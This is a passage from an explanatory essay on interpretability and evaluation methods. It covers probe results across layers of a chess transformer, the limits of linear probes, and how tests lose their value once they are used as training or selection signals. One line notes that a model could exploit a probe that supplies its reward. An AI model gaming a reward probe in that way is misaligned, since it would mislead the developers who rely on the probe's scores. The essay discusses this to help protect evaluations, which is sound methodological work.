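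The drop across layers doesn't show that the model uses alien concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) saw a similar pattern for a few concepts, including threats, in a network trained only by self-play. They suggest that the network either uses the information and then discards it or encodes it in a more complex, nonlinear way. For example, once the chess transformer has used a knight outpost to judge a move, its last layers may retain only the judgment. A high score in an early layer may also partly reflect how easy the concept is to read from the board. McGrath and colleagues checked this by fitting probes to the raw input, but the later study doesn't report that comparison.

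A lower probe score shows that a concept is harder for that probe to read at that layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point about linear probes in general. Researchers can compare a linear probe with a more flexible one, as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) does. If only the flexible probe succeeds, and it passes a control task, the information is probably still there in a nonlinear form.

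If both fail, researchers can change the concept in an early layer and see whether the model's moves change. Lomasov and colleagues ran no interventions. To call the later representations alien, researchers would also need some evidence of what they represent instead.

### When a test becomes a training signal

Suppose developers add the 100 conflict pairs to the reward model's training data, and its accuracy on them rises from 50 to 100 percent. The model may have learned to judge quality or just memorized those pairs. The score is no longer independent evidence of which happened, because training on the pairs would have raised it either way.

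Selecting among finished networks has a similar effect. If 20 scorers each have a true accuracy of 50 percent on conflicts, the best of them will score about 59 percent on average on a set of 100 conflicts, by luck. A developer who keeps that scorer needs new conflicts to measure its accuracy. The same rule applies to a probe that supplies a reward. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents some ways of exploiting it, but a second probe trained on the same labels could share its mistakes.

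Interventions also become less informative when researchers train them to have a large effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied a method that learns which direction of a representation to copy from one input to another. In a small model that judges film reviews, copying one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. They then changed only the method's objective, training it to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Across fourteen models, this removed most of this kind of excess, so the large effect had come mainly from training the direction to produce one.

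Evaluators can protect a test by keeping some conflict inputs out of training, tuning and model selection. If the network fails on them and the developers change the objective in response, evaluators need a fresh set to test the next network.
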